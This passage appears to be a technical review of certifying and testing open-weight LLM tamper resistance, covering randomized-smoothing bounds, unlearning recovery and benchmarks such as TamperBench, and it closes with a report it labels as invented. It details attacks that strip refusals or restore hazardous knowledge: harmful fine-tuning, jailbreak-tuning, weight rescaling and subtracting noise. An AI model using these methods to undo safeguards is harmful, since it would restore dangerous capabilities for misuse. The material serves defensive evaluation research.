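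$$\sigma = \frac{0.071}{\Phi^{-1}(0.9)} = \frac{0.071}{1.28} \approx 0.055$$

The table repeats the calculation for four other distances. Only the distances come from the paper, and the last two columns follow from the theorem.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance | Multiple of the certified radius | σ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, learning rate 0.000001 | 0.071 | 18 | 0.055 |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 | 65 | 0.20 |
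| Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 | 820 | 2.5 |
| Return to the base model | 25.98 | 6,800 | 20 |
| Official long-context version | 152.06 | 40,000 | 119 |

Each σ in the table assumes that the model still refuses 90% of harmful requests with that much noise. But the model solved no programming problems at a noise scale of 0.006, about a ninth of the noise that the shortest run requires. A broken model might still pass the safety test, because gibberish doesn't help anyone carry out a harmful request.

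The paper gives a guaranteed radius of 0.01 without deriving it. With σ = 0.003 and a starting refusal rate of 0.9, the theorem guarantees a refusal rate of only 2% at that distance, so 0.01 may be a rough order-of-magnitude estimate. Even the larger noise scale in the paper's appendix, σ = 0.03, would give a radius of only 0.038, about half the distance the harmful run covers.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that common fine-tuning runs leave the guaranteed region. They argue that ordinary runs can safely go much further because the guarantee is for the worst direction, which those runs don't follow. This argument is reasonable for a harmless dataset but not for the harmful run, which they found moves in nearly the worst direction for safety.

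Chen and colleagues also compare these distances with the length of the noise vector, about 251 at σ = 0.003, and conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin. Distance alone can't show this, because the base model that Qwen's developers turned into the chat model is only 26 away. Chen and colleagues left base models out of their tests because such models can't hold a conversation. Someone could therefore undo all of the chat and safety training by moving the weights about a tenth as far as the noise does.

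A single training step can move the weights farther than the certificate covers. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues note in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) that many language models fail to learn at learning rates below 0.000001. At that rate, one full Adam step on 7 billion weights covers a distance of about 0.084, or 22 times the certified radius.

By this estimate, the whole harmful run moved the weights less than one full step would, possibly because a 16-bit number format rounded many of the updates away. In the Alpaca runs, raising the learning rate by a factor of 3.3 made the distance 12.6 times as long, which fits this guess. If rounding is the cause, an attacker who keeps the weights in 32 bits would probably move them further than the table suggests.

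### Why the radius is so short

Noise with σ = 0.003 has a length of 251, but this is spread over 7 billion directions, so the noise moves the weights only about 0.003 along any one of them. A model could refuse every harmful request until its weights move more than 0.0038 along one particular direction, and then comply with all of them. The noise would move the weights past that threshold in 10% of draws, so the model's smoothed refusal rate would be 90%, the same as the lower bound for Qwen. A certificate based only on that rate must also hold for this model, so it can't certify a radius larger than 0.0038.

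A proof that used more information about the network might certify a larger distance, but the harmful run probably limits how much larger. Chen and colleagues did not test whether that run also defeats the model with the noise switched on. If it does, no valid certificate at σ = 0.003 can guarantee refusals above one half beyond a distance of 0.071, so a better proof could extend the certified distance by a factor of at most about 18.

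The theorem also limits what training with noise can achieve. Suppose an attack of length r pushes the smoothed refusal rate from p to below one half. Then

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) < r$$

As long as a run of length 0.071 succeeds against the noisy model, no optimizer can make that model refuse 90% of harmful requests at σ = 0.055. Widening the basin will stop working unless it also makes the attack longer.

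This creates a problem for Chen and colleagues' hopes for larger models. They argue that basins widen with model size while the distance needed to learn a new task shrinks, so all fine-tuning might eventually fit inside the guaranteed region. But complying with harmful requests is also a task a model can learn. If a larger model could learn it within a shorter distance, the inequality implies that it would tolerate less noise. So the two trends can't both continue indefinitely for safety, though they might for abilities that nobody is trying to remove.

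### The bound turned round for unlearning

The theorem's ceiling on the accuracy an unlearned model can recover is just as loose. Suppose a model with noise of σ = 0.003 still scores 26% on the WMDP biology questions, the same as Fan and colleagues' unlearned models without noise. After a move of 0.003, less than a twentieth as long as the harmful run on Qwen, the ceiling is already 64%, about the original Zephyr model's score. A provider would need σ = 0.18 to keep the ceiling at 40% after a move of 0.071.

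Four-choice questions make the certificate look especially weak because random guessing still scores about 25%. If the test required written answers and the noisy model got only 1% right, the ceiling would be 9% after a move of σ. It would reach 50% after 2.3σ, compared with 0.64σ for the multiple-choice test. A developer who wants to certify forgetting should therefore choose a test that is hard to pass by guessing.

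These ceilings follow from the theorem, but Chen and colleagues do not certify an unlearned model. The nearest published comment on other attempts is from Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, who wrote in February 2026 that no existing method for resisting harmful training, including unlearning methods such as NPO, came with theoretical guarantees.

### Noise that an attacker can switch off

The theorem bounds the average score of noisy copies around the fine-tuned weights, but not the score at the fine-tuned weights themselves, because a single point contributes nothing to an average over a continuous region. In principle, every noisy copy could refuse a request that the fine-tuned model complies with. For open weights, the certificate therefore offers no guarantee at any distance from the original weights.

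A developer could stop an attacker from subtracting the noise by adding one draw of it to the weights and publishing only the result, but the bound would not apply to fine-tuning of those weights. The proof assumes that the change δ does not depend on the noise. An attacker who fine-tunes the published weights computes every gradient at a point that already includes the noise, so δ depends on it.

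The same dependence can arise in a hosted service, so the provider should train the customer's model without the serving noise and draw fresh noise afterwards. If the provider keeps one draw for a long time, a customer can also search for prompts that happen to work on that noisy copy. The certificate covers a fixed benchmark, not prompts that someone chose after studying one noisy model.

### Limiting the distance in a hosted service

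A provider can also keep the model inside the certified region during training. After each step, it measures how far the weights are from the original weights and, if the distance exceeds the certified radius, moves them back to the edge of the region. The guarantee then holds for any dataset the customer uploads. The provider has to measure from the original model in every job, because a customer could otherwise move the weights twice as far by running two jobs in a row.

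A customer who stays inside the guaranteed region may be unable to teach the model anything. A radius of 0.0038 allows an average change of about 0.00000005 per weight, which a 16-bit format would mostly round away. The gentler Alpaca run moved the weights 65 times as far as this radius allows. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models with wider basins could learn more within such a limit, but they did not test this by fine-tuning a model inside the guaranteed region.

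Letting customers train only a small part of the model could increase the certified radius. The theorem applies to any group of weights if the provider freezes the rest, so only the trainable weights need noise. If curvature were spread evenly across the weights, the second-order formula implies that adding noise to only a hundredth of them would allow ten times the noise scale for the same average rise in the loss. The certified radius would then grow from 0.0038 to about 0.038.

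This calculation is speculative because curvature is uneven, and a run that can change fewer weights may have to move each of them further. But restricting which weights a customer can train lets the provider add noise only to those weights. Chen and colleagues added noise to all the weights, so their results don't show how much this would help.

### Distance depends on how the weights are scaled

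An attention layer compares tokens by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, each computed with its own weight matrix. Multiplying the query weights by 10 and dividing the key weights by 10 leaves the products unchanged, so the model gives the same answers. If the query matrix has a million weights of about 0.02, this change moves the model's weights a distance of about 180, whereas a fine-tuning run that moves them 0.071 can remove the model's refusals.

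The theorem remains true after rescaling, but its inputs change. Noise of the same σ is now ten times as large relative to the key weights, so the smoothed score may fall. If the provider rescales the noise along with the weights, the noisy model behaves exactly as before. A change of variables in the proof then replaces ‖δ‖/σ in the bound with

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

where σᵢ is the noise scale for weight i. What matters is the length of a change relative to the noise. By this measure, the harmful run was about 24 units long and the certificate covers 1.28. A radius stated without its noise scale says nothing about the strength of the protection.

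In a hosted service, the provider fixes the scaling of the weights before customers use it, but an open-weight attacker can choose the scaling, which affects how fast training works. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove this for plain gradient descent in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Multiplying one group of weights by α and dividing another by α, without changing the function, has the same effect on training as dividing the first group's learning rate by α² and multiplying the second group's by α².

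The effect was tested on two versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model, one of them trained on data filtered to remove certain hazardous documents. After 293 attack updates on WMDP biology questions, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the attack data and the unfiltered one 68.9%. Rescaling the filtered model's queries and keys before the attack raised its accuracy to 69.3%. Without rescaling, the unfiltered model took 125 updates to reach 60% and the filtered model took 150. Rescaling the unfiltered model in a way that slowed training increased its time to 225 updates.

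The exact figures are uncertain because each setting had only three runs, with standard deviations of several points. But the experiment shows that a model can seem slow to relearn partly because of how its weights are scaled. Training with noise could have the same effect if it changed the scale of some weights, so slower relearning after smoothing does not by itself prove that the knowledge is harder to recover.

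### Other guarantees

Several papers from 2026 try to prove something about fine-tuning without adding noise when the model runs. *CurvDelta* comes closest to the smoothing certificate because it also uses the size of the weight change. *CurvDelta* (2026) concerns a developer who wants to teach or remove something without damaging the model's other abilities. It bounds the damage by

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_l \kappa_l\,\|\Delta W_l\|^2$$

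where ΔW_l is the change to the weights of layer l, and κ_l limits the curvature in that layer. Halving a change cuts its bound to a quarter. The bound holds only if the loss is quadratic near the original weights and the curvature of different layers does not interact. A developer can keep an edit small enough for this to be roughly true, but an attacker has no reason to. It also protects the abilities that the developer wants to keep, and gives no limit on relearning.

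#### Controlling the speed of training

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues aim to make harmful training slow instead of limiting how far it moves the weights. On a quadratic loss with curvature h, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2/h. If the curvature is high enough, the only stable learning rates are so small that rounding or other numerical error is larger than the updates.

Their method, SpecDef, creates this curvature on purpose. In a few weight matrices, it enlarges some of the singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs. It also adds layers that undo the extra stretching, so the model's outputs stay the same but training becomes unstable. With a multiplier of 10,000, training to restore hazardous biology knowledge to an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B model diverged at all five learning rates tested. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues count this divergence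 as a success for the defence.

The theory is less conclusive than the experiment. In the paper's formulas, the number of training steps grows with curvature, but in standard optimization theory this is a number of steps that is enough for training to converge. A large value therefore weakens the guarantee of fast training, but it does not prove that every attack on a particular model will be slow.

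Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows enough about their defence can restore fast training by enlarging the model. The resources this takes grow linearly with the model's size. The result applies to a broad class of methods that control how quickly training converges. The researchers therefore recommend SpecDef for preventing accidental misuse and do not claim that it will stop a determined attacker.

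The SpecDef paper directly challenges smoothing, because SpecDef sharpens the loss and smoothing flattens it. The paper describes simple flattening as "unlikely to succeed" because it lets the attacker use a larger learning rate. On a quadratic loss with curvature h, a learning rate of 1/h reaches the minimum in one step, however flat the loss is. If a developer makes the attacker's loss 100 times flatter, the attacker can use a learning rate 100 times larger.

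This objection is strongest when the attacker cares only about the forgotten knowledge. A higher learning rate may also damage the model's other abilities, which a practical attacker wants to keep. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues allow that a more selective reduction in curvature might provide some resistance, but their tests give little support to the usual flattening methods. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a model unlearned with NPO took 40 steps to get back above 60% on WMDP biology, and one unlearned with NPO and SAM took 43.

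SpecDef would also be hard to combine with a smoothing certificate. Its extra layers cancel stretching that can reach a factor of 10,000 or more, so small errors in their weights act on greatly enlarged activations. If every weight received the same level of noise, the model could probably tolerate only a tiny fraction of the usual σ, and the certified radius would shrink with it.

SpecDef slows training on any dataset, including harmless ones. A related paper, *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), aims to control curvature for a chosen kind of data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say the guarantees in both curvature papers depend on specified assumptions about the attack. By contrast, the smoothing theorem allows any optimizer and any data but limits the distance.

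#### Removing information

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove that removing every trace of the target knowledge from a model before release does not guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it. They measure these traces with mutual information, which is zero when an observer can learn nothing about the correct answer from the model's internal state.

The simplest example has one weight, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and the model outputs ax. At a = 0 the output is always zero, so it contains no information about the answer. The squared loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at zero is −1. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right. Unlearning had removed the answer from the output, but the input still contained everything the model needed to relearn it.

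They conclude that a certificate has to limit the progress an attack can make, not just describe the model at release. Smoothing sets this limit according to how far the attack moves the weights. In the one-weight example, with noise of scale σ on a, the sign of the output is right half the time before the attack. After the attack's step, it is right with probability Φ(1/σ), exactly the maximum the theorem allows. Noise with σ = 1 would limit the recovered accuracy to 84%, but only because the noise itself makes the restored model wrong in the other 16% of cases.

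## How to test a smoothed model before trusting it

Certificates at usable noise levels cover only a tiny part of the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights, so a smoothed model has to be judged mainly by testing. The results depend heavily on how hard the tester tries to break the model. A review of tampering research by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked the models.

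### The setting and the attacker's budget

The tester first has to establish who will hold the weights. If the developer plans to publish them, the tester should attack the noise-free model and assume the attacker controls every part of training. If a provider hosts the model and adds noise each time the model answers, the tester should attack it through the same service, under the provider's limits on training and with fresh noise for each answer.

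The test should next specify the attacker's budget, including the number of samples, the number of training steps, the batch size and the number of attempts. The sample count alone doesn't determine how much training the attacker does. One pass over 60 samples gives 60 updates if the attacker updates after every sample, but 15 if the attacker uses batches of four. Attackers can also create more samples by rewriting the ones they have. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which builds safeguards into open models by filtering their pre-training data, includes prompts that ask for a scientific document to be rewritten as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam. An attacker with 60 passages could use prompts like these to produce several hundred training texts.

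In their WMDP attacks, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned on at most 60 samples for one epoch or 20 samples for three, so the model never processed more than 60 samples, counting repeats. On MUSE they used up to 400 samples for Books and 600 for News, but only against plain NPO and NPO with SAM. They therefore tested their randomly smoothed model only against the smaller WMDP attacks.

In the rescaling experiment by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, a model pre-trained on filtered data needed about 150 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the attack questions. Fan and colleagues' WMDP attacks made at most 60 updates, so they would probably have ended before even that model had learned the material. The comparison is rough because the models, data and batch sizes differ, but it suggests that a test of smoothing should continue for at least several hundred steps, and preferably for thousands.

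### A fair comparison

The right baseline is the same unlearning method without noise and with equal compute. Smoothing with three noise draws per step uses 500 gradient computations over 125 steps, so plain NPO should run for 250 steps and SAM, which needs three gradients per step, for about 167. Each method should also have the same number of attempts at choosing its learning rate and retain weight. Otherwise, smoothing could perform better only because its developer tuned it more carefully.

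The models should also start the attack from the same level of forgetting. Xiao and colleagues saved a copy of the model after every epoch of unlearning, attacked each copy, and compared copies with nearly the same accuracy on the forget questions. Their method still performed better. For a multiple-choice test, it would also help to match the log-probability of the correct answers, since this can differ even between models with chance-level accuracy.

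The result also depends on the random noise used in unlearning, so the tester should repeat both the unlearning and the attack, for example by unlearning with three random seeds and attacking each resulting model five times.

### Varying the attack

The tester should vary the amount of data, the number of epochs and the learning rate in combination, not just one at a time. The learning rate matters especially for smoothing, because a flatter loss may let an attacker take larger steps. The tests should include both full fine-tuning and low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices. Noise in every direction may not protect equally well against both.

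The kind of training data can matter more than any of these settings. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) attacked models that had unlearned facts about the invented authors in TOFU by training them on retain data, forget data or both. The figures below are for Llama-3.2-3B and measure how much of the forgotten text the model still reproduces, so lower is better. The reference model was never trained on the forget set.

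| Model | Before the attack | Retain data | Forget data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |

Before the attacks, RMU appeared to have forgotten slightly more than the reference model. Either kind of data alone restored fairly little of the text, but the two together restored most of it. A tester who tried each kind of data only separately would have greatly overestimated RMU.

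#### The worst result and the mean

An attacker can run many configurations and keep the most successful model, so the worst result for the defender matters more than the mean. Suppose five attacks bring accuracy to 40%, 42%, 43%, 45% and 63%. The mean is 46.6%, but the attacker can keep the model that scores 63%.

The mean accuracy across attacks is still useful because it indicates how much an attacker would need to search. The worst result, which is the highest accuracy any attack reaches, is also partly luck. If 40 attacks were equally strong and each accuracy had an independent standard error of 1.4 percentage points, the highest would overstate the true accuracy by about 3 points on average. The tester can avoid this bias by using half of the questions to choose the strongest attack and reporting that attack's accuracy on the other half.

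#### General ability and distance

The tester should measure general ability before and after unlearning, and again after the attack. The last measurement lets the tester exclude attacks that only damage the model's general ability. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without limiting how much ability it could lose, full fine-tuning lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 59% to 18%.

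The limit on lost ability should be relative to the original model, because an attack can repair damage from unlearning. In Chen, Hsieh and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.2-1B, gradient ascent left the model with an ability score of 0.199. Fine-tuning on retain data raised the score to 0.598, about the level of the reference model, and brought back some of the forgotten text. A limit that allowed the attacker to lose no more than a tenth of 0.199 would not have constrained this attack.

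For every attack, the tester should record how far the weights moved, calculated in 32-bit precision. This distance shows whether any certificate covers the run. It can also reveal that an attack failed for a trivial reason, such as a learning rate so low that rounding cancelled most of the updates.

### Slower relearning or removed knowledge

A short attack can't distinguish a model that relearns slowly from one that has lost the knowledge. The figures below assume that accuracy rises from 25% towards a final level and that the remaining gap shrinks exponentially:

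| Hypothetical model | After 20 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning, final level 64% | 50% | 64% |
| Three times slower, same final level | 36% | 64% |
| Knowledge partly removed, final level 40% | 34% | 40% |

The last two models look almost equally resistant after 20 steps, but only one is still resistant after 300. The tester should therefore run the attack at several learning rates, plot accuracy throughout, and continue each run until accuracy stops rising. A plateau at one learning rate may only mean that training has stalled.

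The final level also needs a baseline, because any capable model can learn new facts from the attack data. The ideal baseline is a model that never had the knowledge, attacked in the same way. If the unlearned model recovers more than this baseline, it probably still contained some of what it was meant to forget. Testing on facts that are not in the attack data makes the difference clearer.

If retraining a large language model is too expensive, a tester can use a smaller model trained on filtered data, or teach a model invented facts and then make it unlearn them. Results from either option may not carry over to knowledge that a large model learned from many sources.

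*UNO* (2025) made this comparison with image generators. The attacker fine-tuned each model on 20 examples for 50 updates, and the paper compares how often the forgotten class returned with how often it appeared in a model retrained without that class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all the unlearned models produced fewer images of the forgotten class than the retrained one, but results differed sharply between datasets. Producing fewer such images is not proof of better removal, because unlearning may have trained the model to avoid the class, which retraining without it does not do.

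Low recovery can also mean that unlearning did nothing. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* describes attacks on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The versions that unlearning had barely changed gained almost nothing from relearning, because they had little to recover. Across all 11, recovery tended to be higher when unlearning had altered the model's treatment of the forgotten concept more, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between recovery and a measure of that change.

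#### Diagnostics in weight space

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, looked for signs of removal in the weights. They worked with image classifiers small enough that they could retrain one as a reference. In one experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. They chose unusual pictures because a classifier can classify typical ones correctly without having been trained on them, which would make forgetting impossible to measure.

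After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was around 50%, similar to the retrained model's. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the retain set alone, which contains none of those pictures. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures returned to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%. The pictures' influence must therefore have remained in the unlearned weights.

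Two measurements helped predict which models would resist relearning. One is the distance between the original and unlearned weights, ‖θᵤ − θ₀‖, which is different from the distance the attacker later moves the weights. Models whose weights moved further during unlearning generally relearned less.

The other is linear mode connectivity. The tester measures accuracy at points along the straight line

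$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_u$$

as α goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, the two models are linearly connected, and unlearning may have made only a shallow change. A collapse in the middle indicates a barrier between them. The retrained model had such a barrier, and so did some of the more resistant unlearned models. Siddiqui and colleagues found distance the more reliable predictor. One of their own methods created a large barrier without moving the weights far, and it resisted relearning less well than the methods that moved them further.

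Weight Distortion, one of the most resistant methods, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight once, then fine-tunes the noisy model on the retain set. Randomized smoothing instead draws new noise at every step and removes it again. The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy. In a language model whose typical weight is about 0.02, this much noise would probably destroy most abilities, and the developer would have to rebuild them from the retain data.

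Distance predicts recovery much less well for language models. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues compared 30 unlearned models that still functioned and found a rank correlation of only −0.36 between distance and recovery, where −1 would be perfect prediction. In their 3B experiments, selective pruning, which removes parts of the network important for the forget set, moved the weights 127 times as far as NPO did. Yet after an attack with both kinds of data, the pruned model reproduced more of the forgotten text than the NPO model (0.443 compared with 0.281). Random noise can also move the weights a long way while ruining the model.

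Their alternative, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), considers which weights moved. For a weight $W_{ij}$, let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical sizes of its input on forget and retain texts. The weight's importance for forgetting and for retaining is

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. If D contains the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, then

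$$\mathrm{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

where the cosine measures how closely two patterns match. A high score means that unlearning changed mainly the weights that matter more for the forget texts. The gradient of a weight is proportional to its input, so an attacker who trains only on retain data can hardly change weights whose inputs are near zero on those data. The argument weakens when the attacker also has forget data.

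Even under an attack with both kinds of data, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with recovery. The correlation was still −0.74 without the models pruned using the researchers' own method, which they had designed to score well. The published scores go above 9, although this formula can't give more than 1, so the researchers must have rescaled them.

FRAG probably can't show whether smoothing works. It separates methods that change selected weights from methods that change nearly all of them, but it gives the second group almost identical scores. Plain NPO, which is in that group, scored between 0.000 and 0.002. NPO with noise also changes nearly every weight, so FRAG probably wouldn't distinguish it from plain NPO. A developer can use these diagnostics to notice suspicious models, but still has to run the fine-tuning attack.

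### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues provide much of the machinery for such tests. TamperBench tests whether a model's refusals survive, and its nine attacks fall into three categories:

| Category | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Accidental weakening | Full and low-rank fine-tuning on harmless text |
| Malicious fine-tuning | Full and low-rank fine-tuning on harmful examples; training on harmful examples in French; three kinds of jailbreak-tuning |
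| Attack without changing the weights | A search for prompt embeddings that draw out harmful answers |

Jailbreak-tuning trains a model on harmful examples that contain fixed wording designed to get around refusals. One of its three versions was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models and had an average harmfulness score of 0.84, compared with 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for low-rank fine-tuning. The other two versions averaged 0.79 and 0.76, so a tester who tried only one of the three could underestimate the danger.

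The 21 models come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have up to 8 billion weights. They include base models, chat models and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. In smaller experiments, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as vulnerable.

Most of the fine-tuning attacks use a harmful training set of 1,350 examples. The search covers learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 and runs of 16 to 1,024 steps. The harmfulness score, StrongREJECT, depends on whether the model complies and on how specific and convincing its answer is, so a less capable model can look well defended. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model and the 8B version refused about equally often, but the smallest scored 0.76 and the 8B version 0.84 because the smaller model's answers were less useful.

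TamperBench limits the loss of ability to one-tenth, measured on 560 MMLU-Pro questions. A model that starts at 45% can therefore lose up to 4.5 percentage points, while the standard error of a single score is about 2 points. A tester would need more questions to compare close results.

#### How the defences ranked

Hossain and colleagues also tested seven alignment-stage defences, which a developer builds into a model before release, on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The most effective was TAR, which simulates a fine-tuning attack during safety training and adjusts the model so that it stays safe afterwards. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks only from 0.85 to 0.79, and it had no effect on the other two models.

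Four other defences, including Booster, stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL, which rewrites the training data, and Targeted Vaccine did worst overall. On the Llama models they reduced the MMLU-Pro score from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and the average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) claims that adversaries cannot remove TAR's safeguards "even after thousands of steps" of fine-tuning. The released version of TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Siddiqui and colleagues found that TAR added no resistance in their image classifiers.

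Another TamperBench experiment shows how misleading a small attack budget can be. Its weaker attack allowed at most 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. Once tuned against this attack, Booster lowered harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength low-rank attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every defence in the experiment, tuned or not.

No defence in TamperBench adds Gaussian noise to the weights. The closest defences are Targeted Vaccine, latent adversarial training and Booster, which perturb the activations or the weights in harmful directions. A developer could run a smoothed model through TamperBench, since the software accepts any local model and includes the WMDP questions. To test unlearning, the attacks would need to use forget data rather than examples of compliance with harmful requests.

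Kuo, Smith and Yadav found that leading defences for open models can fail under simple attacks (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, 2026).

### An example of a test report

The following report and its figures are invented. A developer wants to publish a model with 7 billion weights after training it to unlearn biosecurity knowledge. The original model scored 64% on the WMDP biology questions and 58% on MMLU.

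| Item | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|
| Setting | Open weights; tests run without noise |
| Defence | NPO with three noise draws, σ = 0.001 per weight, 125 steps |
| Baseline | Plain NPO, 250 steps, same number of tuning attempts |
| Reference | Model of the same size, trained on filtered data |
| Attack data | 20 to 5,000 passages from forget data, retain data or both |
| Attack training | Full and low-rank; up to 2,000 steps; learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 |
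| Repetitions | Three unlearned models per method; 40 attack configurations for each |
| Limit on lost ability | MMLU of at least 52% after the attack |

The tester chose the strongest configuration on half of the WMDP questions and calculated all the WMDP results from the other half:

| Invented result | Plain NPO | NPO with noise | Filtered reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP before the attack | 26% | 26% | 31% |
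| MMLU before the attack | 46% | 45% | 57% |
| WMDP after 20 samples, one epoch | 41% | 34% | 31% |
| Mean WMDP over all valid attacks | 57% | 53% | 36% |
| Worst WMDP result, at the plateau | 63% | 62% | 42% |
| MMLU after the worst attack | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| Steps to reach 50% on WMDP | 40 | 110 | Not reached |
| Distance moved in the worst attack | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Smoothing appears to help against the short attack, after which the smoothed model's accuracy is 7 percentage points lower than plain NPO's. After the longest attacks, both models return almost to the original score, while the filtered model levels off at 42%. The noise makes the attacker take nearly three times as many steps to reach 50%, but most of the knowledge is still in the weights. The invented report therefore describes smoothing as a delay and recommends that the developer assume attackers will recover the knowledge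 when deciding on release.
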